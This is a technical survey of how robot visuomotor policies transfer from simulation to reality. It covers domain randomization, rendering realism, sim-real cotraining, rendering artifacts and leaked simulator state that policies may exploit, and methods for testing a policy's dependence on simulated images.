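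A possible explanation is that the usual procedure creates its own shortcut. With 100 demonstrations and thousands of textures, nearly every demonstration has a unique background, so the policy can learn that a certain marble pattern goes with a certain cup position. One viewpoint per task became a similar shortcut in Xing and colleagues' experiments. The policy can't use the background this way if it changes in every frame.

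Some failures don't come from appearance. Jin and colleagues also took a policy trained on unvaried demonstrations and trained it further with reinforcement learning in the same unvaried simulator. Its average real-world success rate rose from 6% to 33%. Because the renderer was the same, the extra training can't have given the policy any new information about real images. It probably made the policy more tolerant of small errors, including errors in perception. When the scenes were varied as well, the success rate reached 43%.

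*A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) found that randomization improved cube grasping on a low-cost real arm. The study varied lighting, colour, camera position and table height together, so it can't separate the effects of appearance from those of geometry.

### A humanoid that opens doors

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, show that a policy can be trained with randomization and no real images. Their policy controls a Unitree G1 humanoid from a colour camera and the robot's own body sensors. They trained it with the teacher-and-student method, then improved the student by reinforcement learning. Every simulated door had its own dimensions, handle, materials and lighting. The lighting came from 5,233 panoramic images that surround the scene, and the renderer imitated motion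 blur and automatic white balance.

The robot succeeded in 83% of attempts on real doors it had never seen, compared with 80% for expert operators who steered the same robot with a virtual-reality headset.

Xue and colleagues trained versions with less of the variation to see what it contributed, and tested each on unfamiliar doors, apparently in simulation. The table gives their success rates on three kinds of door, with 120 trials for each version.

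| Appearance in training | Push, lever handle | Pull, lever handle | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey surfaces, fixed lighting | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Random solid colours, varied lighting | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| All textures, fixed lighting | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| 10% of the textures, varied lighting | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All textures, varied lighting | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

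Plain random colours, like those in early work on domain randomization, bring most of the benefit, and training with a tenth of the textures works nearly as well as training with all of them. Xue and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of textures over solid colours to modern high-fidelity rendering. But the test doors also had realistic textures, taken from a set held back from training, so the comparison favours policies trained on textures. It doesn't show how a policy trained on solid colours would have done on a real door.

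*VLK* (2026) reports a similar test on a humanoid that uses a camera to walk. When the simulated lighting and camera were varied at random, a policy trained without variation succeeded in 41% of trials. Varying only the camera in training raised this to 48%, varying only the lighting to 87%, and varying both to 90%. The policy trained without variation clearly depended on fixed lighting. Again, the test applied the same kinds of change as the training, so it measured the benefit of varied training under the most favorable conditions.

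### Does variety remove the dependence or only hide it?

Randomization may only teach a policy to ignore the properties that differ between its training images. Those images all come from one renderer, so if every image is in perfect focus, the policy can still rely on perfect focus, however much the textures vary.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the objection. They trained two policies on the same varied images. One learned only to imitate the demonstrated actions, while the other, called DILL, also learned to predict a summary of the next few frames. The correct summaries came from a separate network that had learned to give the same summary for the same movement even if the viewpoint, background or image quality changed.

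| LIBERO-Plus condition | Imitation only | DILL |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| Lighting | 56.8% | 69.4% |
| Background | 50.5% | 70.0% |
| Blur, fog and glass | 6.3% | 68.7% |

Both policies were trained on the same variety of data and performed equally well on ordinary images, but one failed almost completely when the image quality changed. Variety in the training data evidently isn't enough by itself to make a policy robust to such changes.

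The order of training may explain part of this. The varied images came in an early stage, and both policies then trained on ordinary LIBERO images. In that last stage, DILL still had its additional objective, but nothing encouraged the first policy to keep its tolerance. The first policy may therefore have gained tolerance from the varied images and then lost it.

Varied training data seems to help when it comes at the end of training. Fei and colleagues continued training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, with textures and settings that differed from those in the test. The policy's success rate with degraded images rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. Its success rates with changed lighting and backgrounds rose by only two or three points, but both were already above 90%.

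A practical reply to the objection is that a robot only needs a policy whose training covered the images its camera will deliver, even if that policy still has some dependences. The door-opening humanoid may well depend on something that all rendered images share, but it still opened most real doors.

Kim and colleagues point out that training a policy to ignore appearance too much can remove information it needs, because the same background pattern can be irrelevant in one task and important in another. A policy can also become robust to some visual changes without an objective that forces it to ignore appearance. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera has no such objective, yet it did better than DILL with changed backgrounds (93.6%) and changed lighting (76.8%), though much worse with degraded images (49.9%).

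Training on real images doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues also trained policies on real demonstrations, then added cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter. A policy trained only to imitate fell from 84% to 64%, and DILL fell from 89% to 82%. Dependence on lighting and background is therefore a general weakness of learned policies, and simulators make it worse because they offer little variation unless someone adds it.

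### Does more realistic rendering help?

Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence that policies rely on a renderer's textures and lighting. They trained the policy with all five kinds of variation but rendered the images in three ways. The simplest version used no ray tracing, and the second traced 4 rays per pixel and left the resulting grain in the image. The third traced 32 rays per pixel, followed each through more reflections, and then removed the remaining grain. A fourth version kept the best rendering but had almost no friction and a two-hundredth of normal gravity.

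| Simulation used in training | Bell, real success | Cup, real success | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ray tracing | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 rays per pixel, grainy | 46% | 23% | 30% |
| 32 rays per pixel, grain removed | 50% | 41% | 38% |
| The same, with absurd physics | 40% | 36% | 30% |

By Jin and colleagues' counts of real trials, ray tracing doubled the average. They call the improvement beyond the second version marginal, which is fair for the bell but not for the cup, where successes rose from 120 to 213 of 520. That improvement may have come from removing the grain rather than from more accurate light. Grain is itself a rendering artifact, and no real camera produces quite the same kind.

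Neither randomization nor realistic rendering made up for the lack of the other here. Average real-world success was 38% with both, 15% with every kind of randomization but no ray tracing, and 7% with no randomization but apparently the best rendering.

Realism may matter so much for this policy because of its pretraining. OpenVLA-OFT processes images with networks pretrained on huge numbers of photographs. A crude render may be so unlike a photograph that these networks extract poor features from it, and varying the textures would not fix that. Realism might matter less for a network that learns mainly from rendered images. None of these studies trained both kinds of network on the same renders, so this explanation is a guess.

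Wildly unrealistic physics lowered performance by only 8 points on average, while removing ray tracing lowered it by 23. In these tasks the robot mostly grasps or presses things, and the policy copies recorded movements, so realistic physics may not matter much. The relative effects of physics and ray tracing are different for pushing.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Engineers can reconstruct a room from photographs instead of modelling it by hand. A popular method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until the rendered views match the photographs. Views from near the original camera positions can look almost exactly like the real room. But the blobs usually store colours as the camera recorded them, including shadows and highlights, so a policy trained in the reconstruction can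 come to depend on the lighting in the photographs.

*AffordSim* (2026) compared reconstructed backgrounds with random textures on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. It tested each combination of variations on four policies that sometimes succeeded, with ten trials each. The totals out of 40 are:

| Varied or added in training | Successes |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed background, object position and lighting | 12/40 |
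| Random textures, object position and lighting | 10/40 |
| Reconstructed background and object position | 11/40 |
| Object position and lighting | 7/40 |
| Reconstructed background and lighting | 2/40 |

A reconstructed background showed no detectable advantage over random textures in 40 trials. Lighting added one success. Leaving out variation in the object's position caused by far the largest drop in success, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that spatial variation matters most.

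### Images translated from simulation

A generative model can also turn simulated images into realistic ones while keeping the positions of the robot and the objects. StereoEngine does this for pairs of stereo images, and *RoboRender* does it for video. *RoboRender* argues that ordinary randomization of textures and colours makes images varied but incoherent, so they still don't match the statistics of real materials and light. It reports zero-shot transfer to a real robot on tasks including opening a drawer and a fridge.

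The generator has to preserve the geometry, or the recorded actions will no longer match the image. Grafting solved this problem for depth images, but colour images have no similarly easy solution because nearly every pixel has to change.

### Training on simulated and real images together

If a team can record some real demonstrations, it can mix them with simulated ones. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, tested this on an arm that pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, guided by two colour cameras. The training loss was

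α × loss on real data + (1 − α) × loss on simulated data,

where α sets how much the real data count. With only 10 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 real trials. Adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, success rose from 10 to 19 of 20. With 150, the policy already succeeded every time and simulation had nothing to add.

These results are for the best of the several values of α that Wei and colleagues tried, but with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat real data alone. Performance dropped abruptly as α approached zero, so a few real examples apparently make a large difference to a policy that otherwise trains in simulation.

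To see how the benefit grows with more data, they replaced the real world with a second simulator that had different lighting, colours and physics. The error on new data from this target simulator was roughly proportional to

(simulated demonstrations)^−0.332 × (target demonstrations)^−0.397.

Doubling the simulated data therefore reduces the error by about 21%, and doubling the target data reduces it by about 24%. Real demonstrations help more, but simulated ones are so much cheaper that they can still reduce the error more for the same money. But the success rate eventually levelled off, and only more target data could raise it further.

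Appearance mattered less than physics in this task. In the two-simulator experiments, shifting the objects' colours hurt performance the least of all the changes tested. Matching the physics exactly raised success by 15.5 points compared with the smallest mismatch. Friction affects how a pushed block slides and turns, so the right movement depends on the physics.

### Should a policy be able to tell simulation from reality?

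Wei and colleagues found that good policies represent simulated and real images differently. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to guess from a policy's internal activity whether an image was simulated or real. The probe was right 100% of the time at the stage where the network has just processed the image, and 74% to 93% of the time just before the policy outputs an action. The network therefore kept much of the information that distinguishes simulated images from real ones.

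Being able to tell simulated images from real ones didn't hurt the policy, and it helped when the physics differed. If the simulated block slides differently from the real one, the same picture requires different pushes in simulation and reality, so the policy needs a way to distinguish them. In the two-simulator experiments, making the images identical slightly lowered success, and adding an explicit label for the simulator restored it. When the physics matched as well, identical images raised success. Perfect rendering therefore hurts only if it hides a difference the policy needs to account for.

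Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain this with a formula. For the type of policy they study, the weight of the real data in choosing an action is

w × p_real / (w × p_real + (1 − w) × p_sim).

Here w is the share of real data in training, and p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current observation and a candidate action match the real and simulated examples. There are three cases:

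- If the network represents simulated and real images completely differently, p_sim is close to zero on the real robot. The weight is then close to 1, and the policy learns nothing from simulation.
- If it represents them identically, p_real and p_sim can be equal. With w = 0.1, the real data then get a weight of only 10%, even on the real robot, and the policy may copy movements that suit the simulator.
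- If the two representations are close but distinct, real examples dominate where they exist and simulated ones fill the gaps.

Their experiments fit the third case. In most settings, policies succeeded more often when their internal representations of simulated and real images were more similar, yet a probe could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The exception was a pair of simulators that looked alike but had different physics, where more similar representations sometimes went with lower success.

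Lei and colleagues then tried to improve joint training on a real robot with three tasks, such as hanging up a mug. Some methods push the representations together. Another gives the policy a label for simulation or reality. The paper averages each method's best result from three values of w, which favours methods with erratic results. Adding up all the trials gives a more cautious comparison:

| Training method | Real successes |
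|---|---|
| Real data only | 25/90 (28%) |
| Simulated and real data | 104/270 (39%) |
| The same, matching the two sets of representations statistically | 105/270 (39%) |
| The same, training the network to fool a classifier | 103/270 (38%) |
| The same, with a label | 109/270 (40%) |
| Label and classifier together | 141/270 (52%) |
| Label and classifier, with weaker use of the label on the robot | 147/270 (54%) |

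Neither making the representations alike nor adding a label helped noticeably on its own, but doing both did. The label gives the network a separate place to store the difference between simulation and reality, so the rest of the representation can become similar without losing that information. Zhang, Leitner and colleagues had similarly found in 2018 that training their network to fool a classifier was not enough for transfer. They also needed real images annotated with the block's correct position.

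## Can a rendered image reveal what no real camera would?

A rendered image can show things that no real camera would record, either because of how the renderer samples the scene or because the simulator draws part of its hidden state into the picture. NVIDIA and its users have documented many sampling faults. Researchers have found policies that exploit hidden state drawn into the image, but in video games and simulated control tasks, and often after adding the cue themselves. No published experiment seems to trace a real robot's failure to aliasing or ghosting.

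### A cable that turns into dashes

Suppose a black cable 2 mm thick hangs in front of a white wall, 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 120 pixels. By the pinhole equation, its image is 120 × 0.002 / 1 = 0.24 pixels wide. A renderer that takes one sample per pixel, at the pixel's centre, makes the pixel black if the cable covers that point and white if it doesn't.

If the cable leans slightly, so that its image shifts sideways by a tenth of a pixel from each row to the next, it crosses one pixel column every ten rows and covers the pixel centres in about 2.4 of them. It therefore appears as black dashes two or three pixels long, separated by gaps of seven or eight. If the cable moves 0.83 mm to the side, every dash moves up or down by one row. One pixel covers 8.3 mm at this distance, so the dashes reveal the cable's position to about a tenth of a pixel.

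A real pixel collects light over most of its area. When the whole width of the cable falls within one pixel, that pixel loses about 24% of its light, and the cable appears as a faint grey line. Taking more samples per pixel brings the render closer to this:

| Samples per pixel, in a regular grid | Appearance of the cable |
|---|---|
| 1 | Black dashes of 2–3 pixels, gaps of 7–8 |
| 4 | Dashes about half as dark, with gaps of 2–3 pixels |
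| 16 | An almost unbroken line, about a quarter as dark |
| Real pixel | An unbroken line, 24% as dark |

The real image still contains the cable's position. Where the line passes from one column to the next, two neighbouring pixels share its darkness, and the ratio between them gives the exact offset. Lens blur and noise make this offset harder to recover but don't erase it. In a colour image, aliasing therefore doesn't necessarily add information, but it does encode the position in dashes that a policy could learn to use and that don't appear in real images.

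Simulated depth images do reveal more than a real depth camera would. The simulator records an exact distance wherever a sample hits the cable, so the cable appears as a dashed line at the correct depth. A stereo camera matches patches several pixels wide and would probably miss a cable this thin. Averaging more samples doesn't help, because the mean of the cable's distance and the wall's distance falls in the empty space between them.

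### How renderers reuse earlier frames

Taking sixteen samples per pixel takes far more computation than taking one, so many renderers spread the samples over several frames. They shift the sampling points by a fraction of a pixel in every frame and blend the new samples with earlier frames. Isaac Lab's *Configuring RTX Rendering Settings* describes two NVIDIA methods of this kind. DLSS renders at low resolution, then uses a neural network, motion data and previous frames to produce a larger image. DLAA applies the same technology at full resolution to get cleaner edges. Denoisers often reuse earlier frames too.

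If the renderer draws at half the final width and height, three quarters of the final pixels have no sample of their own in the current frame. The network fills them in from samples in earlier frames and from what it has learned about typical images.

A simplified version of the blending is

shown image = a × new image + (1 − a) × previous shown image,

where a is between 0 and 1. Take a = 0.2, and suppose an object suddenly jumps elsewhere. Its old image keeps 80% of its strength in the first new frame, 51% after three frames and less than 0.1% after 32.

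Renderers normally do better than this by working out where each surface was in the last frame and discarding old colours that no longer fit. The method can fail when an object jumps instead of moving, or when a moving object uncovers a surface that has no history. It can also fail when only a shadow moves, because the floor hasn't moved and its old colour still looks valid.

### Which faults have NVIDIA and its users documented?

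NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, a page about its simulator Isaac Sim, lists several faults that affect rendered training images:

- At low resolutions, especially below 600 by 600 pixels, the default mode of DLSS may render edges incorrectly or make them transparent. NVIDIA recommends the slower quality mode.
- The denoiser can leave white speckles on materials in simple scenes. Switching to a more stable version of it can introduce ghosting instead.
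- Simulated depth images can contain unwanted noise, which users can remove by turning anti-aliasing off.

Policies often use images far smaller than 600 by 600 pixels. Isaac Lab's guide recommends at least 100 by 100 per camera with DLSS and suggests DLAA for anything smaller. Some of Isaac Lab's own tasks used images below that size until recently.

Users on NVIDIA's forum have reported ghosting. In *Artifacts in replicator images*, Marvin reported that a pallet's shadows remained at its previous position. Rendering three frames for each saved image made the shadows stronger. They disappeared only with 32 frames per image, a different anti-aliasing method and one lighting effect turned off. In *Turn offasset fading when changed*, the outline of a cube remained at its old position, and a user traced the problem to the default denoiser and anti-aliasing. In *Blurry Camera Images*, a thread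 started by a user training with reinforcement learning, another user posted an image with a yellow ghost where a yellow object had been. The reply attributed the ghost to the object's sudden jump, after which the renderer needs extra frames to clear its old data.

Every training episode begins with such a jump, because the simulator moves the robot and objects to new starting positions. NVIDIA developer peterd-NV (2025) reported ghosting with DLSS in Isaac Lab's visuomotor tasks and proposed a code change in pull request 3818, *Add parameter to specify number of rerenders after environment reset*. The change lets users render the new scene several times before the policy receives its first image. It also gave most of the visuomotor tasks three extra renders and DLAA, and enlarged the images in a block-stacking task from 84 by 84 to 200 by 200 pixels. One task kept anti-aliasing off and got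 a single extra render.

A reviewer objected to the extra computation. Reinforcement learning may run over 10,000 copies of a task at once, and when one copy resets, the simulator renders all of them again. If episodes last 500 steps, about 20 copies reset at every step, so adding three renders whenever any copy resets would raise the total from one render per step to four.

peterd-NV checked that policies for two robots performed as expected with the new settings. This doesn't show whether earlier policies had used the ghosts, particularly since the image size and the anti-aliasing changed at the same time. The extra renders also clear only the traces left by a reset, so ghosts behind moving objects can remain.

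Some documented faults remove information instead of adding it. Isaac Lab's *Release Notes* describe a fault in version 2.0's tiled rendering, which draws the camera images from all copies of the scene as tiles in one large picture. With certain kinds of object, the segmentation masks were correct in the first tile and blank in all the others. A policy trained on 1,000 copies would have received 999 blank masks for every correct one and would probably have learned to ignore masks. Version 2.0 also changed the lighting to render faster, and the developers reversed this in version 2.0.2, so a policy trained in one version and tested in the other would receive different images of the same scene.

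### What could a ghost tell a policy?

Ghosting can reveal how an object is moving from a single image. Suppose a gripper moves to the right at 20 cm/s, half a metre from the camera, and the renderer draws 20 images a second. The gripper moves 1 cm between images, which is 2.4 pixels at a focal length of 120 pixels. A faint copy of the gripper 2.4 pixels to its left therefore indicates that it is moving right at 20 cm/s.

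Blur in a real camera's image also reveals some motion. With a 10-millisecond exposure, the same gripper smears over about half a pixel. But under steady light, the blur looks the same whether the gripper moves left or right, while the ghost appears only on the side the gripper came from.

This information is rarely new for the robot's own arm, since most policies also receive joint readings and many receive several recent images. A ghost could matter more for a rolling ball or an object on a conveyor belt. A ghost that remains after a reset could also mark the first moments of an episode. A policy might learn to start moving when it detects this trace of the previous episode, which a real camera would never provide.

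Information about past motion can harm a policy even in the simulator where it trained. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, a demonstrator waiting in a car at a red light brakes for many frames, then accelerates when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets every frame right except one, so its training error is very low, but it never drives off.

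They expect the problem when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. A policy that sees only the current frame normally avoids the problem, because one frame doesn't show the previous action. Ghosting could change that by leaving traces of earlier frames in the current one.

Wen and colleagues tested six simulated control tasks in which policies received the robot's state rather than images. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the network predicted the imitating policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. Its mean squared error for the imitator was about a third of its error for the expert with a running cheetah, and about 1/38 with a humanoid. The tasks with the largest difference also tended to have the lowest rewards, and some of the cheetahs never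 started to run, so the more predictable actions may not simply reflect smoother movement.

### Markers drawn for people

Simulators draw many visual aids to help the person at the screen. These don't exist in the real world, and if they appear in the policy's camera images, they can reveal privileged state directly. *Gripper-Based Robot*, a guide to recording demonstrations with a simulated arm, describes a small green sphere that marks exactly where to put a cube and turns red while the robot is following the operator's hand. If the recorded images include the sphere, the policy can find the target without understanding the scene, and the colour may also reveal whether the demonstrator is moving the arm.

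Arrows that show a commanded direction, or lines from the gripper to its planned position, could leak state in the same way. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Debug Drawing* describes tools for drawing lines and points in the viewport, the window where the user watches the simulation. It is easy to check whether they also appear in the policy's camera by saving one of its images.

The icons that show the user where cameras are can also block simulated sensors, according to NVIDIA's list of known issues. The setting that displays these icons persists between sessions, so the same program may produce different images on two computers.

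Giving the policy a goal position in training is fair if the user of the real robot will also give it target coordinates. The goal position becomes a leak when nobody will supply it on the real robot, or when training shows it as a green sphere that is absent in deployment.

### ManiSkill's list of hidden objects

ManiSkill can keep such markers out of the policy's images. In *Selectively rendering visuals in subsets of camera groups*, discussion 833 on the project's GitHub page, a user wanted to show the arm's target position while steering the arm, but hide it from the policy. The solution was to add the marker to a list of objects that the simulator hides whenever it renders the policy's sensors and shows again when it renders a view for people. ManiSkill's cube-picking task hides its own goal marker the same way.

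In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.sapien_env*, the function that collects camera data first hides each object on this list. But the list is empty by default, so the function hides only the markers that the task's programmer remembered to register.

Hiding an object can also cause errors. When the physics runs on a graphics card, ManiSkill can't switch an object's visibility while the simulation is running, so it moves the object very far away. It doesn't allow this for objects that can collide, since moving them would change the simulation. A user, fffffq00 (2026), in *Suggest*, found that the method fails for markers merged into one group across parallel copies of the task. The group doesn't record that its members are hidden, so code that reads a marker's position gets the faraway location. A reward based on the distance to the goal would then be badly wrong, even though the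 policy's images look clean. A ManiSkill maintainer confirmed the bug and promised to look into it.

### Neighbours, numbered objects and solid glass

Three other possible leaks need no marker. The first can occur when a simulator runs many copies of a task side by side in one world, where a camera may see the neighbouring robots. With the same 120-pixel focal length, a robot 1 m tall and 2.5 m away is 48 pixels high. Neighbours at random stages of their episodes are mostly a distraction. But if all copies start together, a policy can infer from a neighbour's posture how much time has passed, and if they also share a goal, it can infer where to go.

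ManiSkill has a mode, recommended only for making videos, that puts all copies of the simulated environment into one view. Its code blocks this mode for five named kinds of image observation, but not for combinations such as colour with segmentation masks, so this check alone would not stop someone from training on a view of every robot at once.

The label numbers in a segmentation mask can give a policy information that a real camera wouldn't. *Renderers*, from the documentation of another simulator, robosuite, describes masks as images with a single channel of label values. If a program always loads the target cup first, the target may always have the number 1 and the other cups higher numbers. A policy that receives the raw numbers can then pick out the right cup among identical ones, which it couldn't do from a camera image. The numbers also show that two visible pieces of a cup, separated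 by the robot's finger, belong to the same object. Shuffling the numbers in every episode stops them from identifying the target, but the pieces of a cup still share a number.

A simulated depth camera can reveal glass that a real one would measure poorly. The depth camera in CARLA, a driving simulator, outputs the renderer's depth buffer, according to CARLA's *Sensors reference*. In any simulator that does this, a window appears at its exact distance if the renderer writes glass into the buffer, and is absent if it doesn't. A real depth camera would usually return holes or false distances. Colour images can have a similar problem. In Isaac Lab's fastest rendering mode, the setting that lets light pass through glass is off by default, so a clear bottle may look opaque and be much easier to find than a real one.

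These are possible leaks. None of these sources reports a policy that used one.

### Policies caught using what was on the screen

In the clearest demonstration, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*) trained policies to imitate an expert at three Atari games. In one version, they added to each image a small symbol showing the expert's previous action. They trained another policy of the same design on the same demonstrations without the symbol.

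In Pong, the policy with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better on demonstrations it hadn't seen, but scored lower when it played. During training, the symbol showed the expert's last action, which was usually a good guide to the next one. During play, it showed the policy's own last action, so a mistake could lead the policy to repeat it.

The symbol was still on the screen during the test, so the policy failed without any change of renderer. By contrast, a policy that relied on a goal marker would do well in simulation, because the marker is a correct guide for as long as it is visible, and would fail only when the marker disappeared.

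De Haan and colleagues also discuss an earlier driving experiment that resembles ghosting more closely. One policy received overhead images of the road, and another also received the car's past positions. The second policy predicted better on held-out data but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the first, though results varied widely between runs.

A policy can learn to rely on such a cue even if no one planted it. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) found that an imitation policy for ordinary Pong relied on the score at the top of the screen. The score doesn't affect where the paddle should go, but in recorded games it can indicate what the expert was doing at that point. Text or timers in a robot simulator's images could have the same effect.

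*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes these problems as a standing hazard of imitation learning, because each known case has needed its own fix or repeated corrections from an expert. It also describes a case that more data can't solve. A small network learns to correct a robot's existing policy, and the right correction is the human operator's action minus the policy's action. The network receives the policy's action as an input, so it can reproduce that part of the answer exactly by copying it. A marker drawn at the goal in every training image poses much the same problem, since it remains a reliable cue however many images of the same kind are added.

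### Signals too faint for people to see

A network can use a cue that people can't see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in CycleGAN, the image converter that Sun and colleagues later used to make simulated depth look real. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps, a second turned maps back into photographs, and training rewarded the pair for recovering the original photograph.

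The second network recovered details that the map didn't seem to contain. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. The first network had encoded them in tiny variations between neighbouring pixels.

Random noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over a few pixels, had little effect, so most of the hidden information must have been in the finest detail.

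CycleGAN learned to use such a signal because its training rewarded one network for writing it and the other for reading it. A normal renderer isn't trained to hide anything. The CycleGAN result proves that a network can read patterns this faint, but not that a robot policy will learn to. Slight noise ruined the early reaching policy that Zhang, Leitner and colleagues describe. That could be because the policy depended on fine detail, but it could just as well be because the noisy input was unfamiliar.

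Using such a converter to make simulated training images look real carries a more direct risk. The converted images may still contain a hidden copy of details from the simulator, and a policy could learn from that copy even though the real camera's images would lack it.

### An experiment that would settle it

To show that aliasing or ghosting causes a real robot to fail, an experiment would have to change only that property. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), which studies camera faults in policies that follow written instructions, has a suitable method for simulation. The renderer leaves selected objects or parts of the arm out of one camera's view, while the physics, the instruction and the other camera's view stay the same. This method would also work for ghosting.

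One could record a set of simulated demonstrations and render it three times: with many samples per pixel and no reuse of earlier frames, with one sample per pixel, and with ghosting. The actions and physics would be identical in all three versions. After training several policies on each version, one could first test them in simulation with false cues. For ghosting, the false cue would be a trace on the wrong side of a moving object. A policy that then reaches for where the object would be if it were moving the other way must be using the ghost.

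The real robot needs a further step, because a lower success rate there could still come from unfamiliar images. The decisive test is to put the artifact into the real camera's pictures:

- For ghosting, software blends each real image with earlier ones in the same way as the renderer.
- For aliasing, the camera records at eight times the width and height. Keeping only every eighth pixel in each direction produces broken lines, while averaging each block of 64 pixels produces smooth ones. At this resolution, the cable from the first example is almost two pixels wide, so it would appear as dashes in the first version and as a faint line in the second.

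If a policy trained with ghosting fails on ordinary camera images and recovers when the software adds ghosts, the missing ghosts caused the failure. A policy trained on clean images should perform the same or worse when the software adds ghosts.

A small effect would take many trials to detect. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 attempts per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a lot of work for one artifact, though Jin and colleagues ran far more real trials.

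## How can such dependence be found before deployment?

Engineers can find much of a policy's dependence on simulated images without moving a robot, by changing one property of the images at a time and checking whether the policy's actions or success rate change. Real trials are still necessary, because a simulator reproduces only the faults that someone has modelled. But a few dozen real trials can't show that failures are rare enough for a robot to work near people.

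It makes sense to run the tests in this order, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Render the same simulated episode again with one sensor property changed | Whether that property affects the policy's actions | Properties of the real camera that nobody has modelled |
| 2. Increase one fault from zero to well beyond the real camera's level | Whether success drops suddenly near the camera's normal level | Combinations of faults |
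| 3. Hide an object or robot part from one camera and leave the physics alone | Which content the policy uses, and from which camera | Whether the content was missing or the image merely looked strange |
| 4. Give the policy recorded real images and compare its actions with those for a matched simulated scene | Whether real images change the actions | Mistakes that build up once the policy controls the robot |
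| 5. Run the same episodes in a replica and in the real place | Whether simulated results predict real ones | The cause of any difference |

### Rendering an episode again

For the first test, a program saves the simulator's full state at every step of an episode, including joint angles, object positions and lights. It then restores each state and renders it twice, once with the original camera settings and once with a change such as holes along the edges of objects. The program gives both versions to the policy and compares the resulting actions. The physics doesn't run during this comparison, so friction and contact forces can't affect the result.

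The policy can then control the simulated robot with each kind of image, from the same starting positions. Comparing the episodes in pairs makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the policy is tested from 150 starting positions, and succeeds from 12 of them only with the original images and from 2 only with the changed ones. The success rate has fallen by less than 7 percentage points, but if the change had no effect, a split at least this uneven among those 14 pairs would occur only 1.3% of the time.

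Testing a fault at many levels reduces the risk of missing a dependence that doesn't show at one level. Rasool and colleagues' simulated arm tolerated 20 times the measured depth noise but could lose 10 points when only 0.5% of the depth was missing, so each fault needs its own range of levels. If success stays the same at every level of a depth fault, their test with depth from another scene can show whether the policy uses depth at all.

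### Black, frozen and selectively edited cameras

*Blackout vs. Freeze*, from September 2026, tests two large pretrained policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. Each policy receives one camera view of the whole scene and one from the robot's wrist. The versions described here also receive proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. A blacked-out camera delivers an empty image, while a frozen camera keeps repeating the image from the moment the fault began.

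| Fault from the start of the episode | π0.5 success | GR00T success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from 450 episodes. Freezing did more damage than blackout, probably because a frozen image looks normal and the policy acts on it.

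The success rate also doesn't measure how dangerous the failures are. On one set of 150 episodes, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% with a black wrist camera and in none with a frozen one. It pushed other objects out of place in 5.3% of episodes with the black camera and 42.7% with the frozen one. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps in 0% of episodes with the black camera and 36% with the frozen one.

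The timing of a fault matters too. When the wrist camera went black only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in 77.3% of episodes. A sweep should therefore vary when a fault begins as well as how strong it is.

To find out what the policies use in each view, the experimenters hid chosen objects or robot parts from one camera at a time. Each result below comes from 150 episodes.

| Hidden from one camera | π0.5 success | GR00T success |
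|---|---|---|
| Objects, scene camera | 42.0% | 82.7% |
| Whole robot, scene camera | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Whole robot, wrist camera | 49.3% | 73.3% |
| Objects, wrist camera | 2.7% | 0.0% |

With everything visible, success was between 94.7% and 98.7%. The comparison runs for the hidden-robot test also had no shadows, so a missing shadow can't explain the drop. GR00T apparently finds objects mainly through the wrist camera. Both policies use the picture of the robot, even though they already get the gripper's position from proprioception.

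Removing an input can exaggerate how much a policy needs it, as with blanked depth images. With the scene camera black, π0.5 succeeded in 22.7% of episodes. The experimenters then replaced the network's internal representation of the black image with an average over normal training images. Success rose to 64.7%, although the average contained no information about the current scene. More than half of the original loss must therefore have come from the network's reaction to the black image. When they trained the policy with black images in 20% of the samples, it reached 94.7% without the scene camera, about as good as with both cameras.

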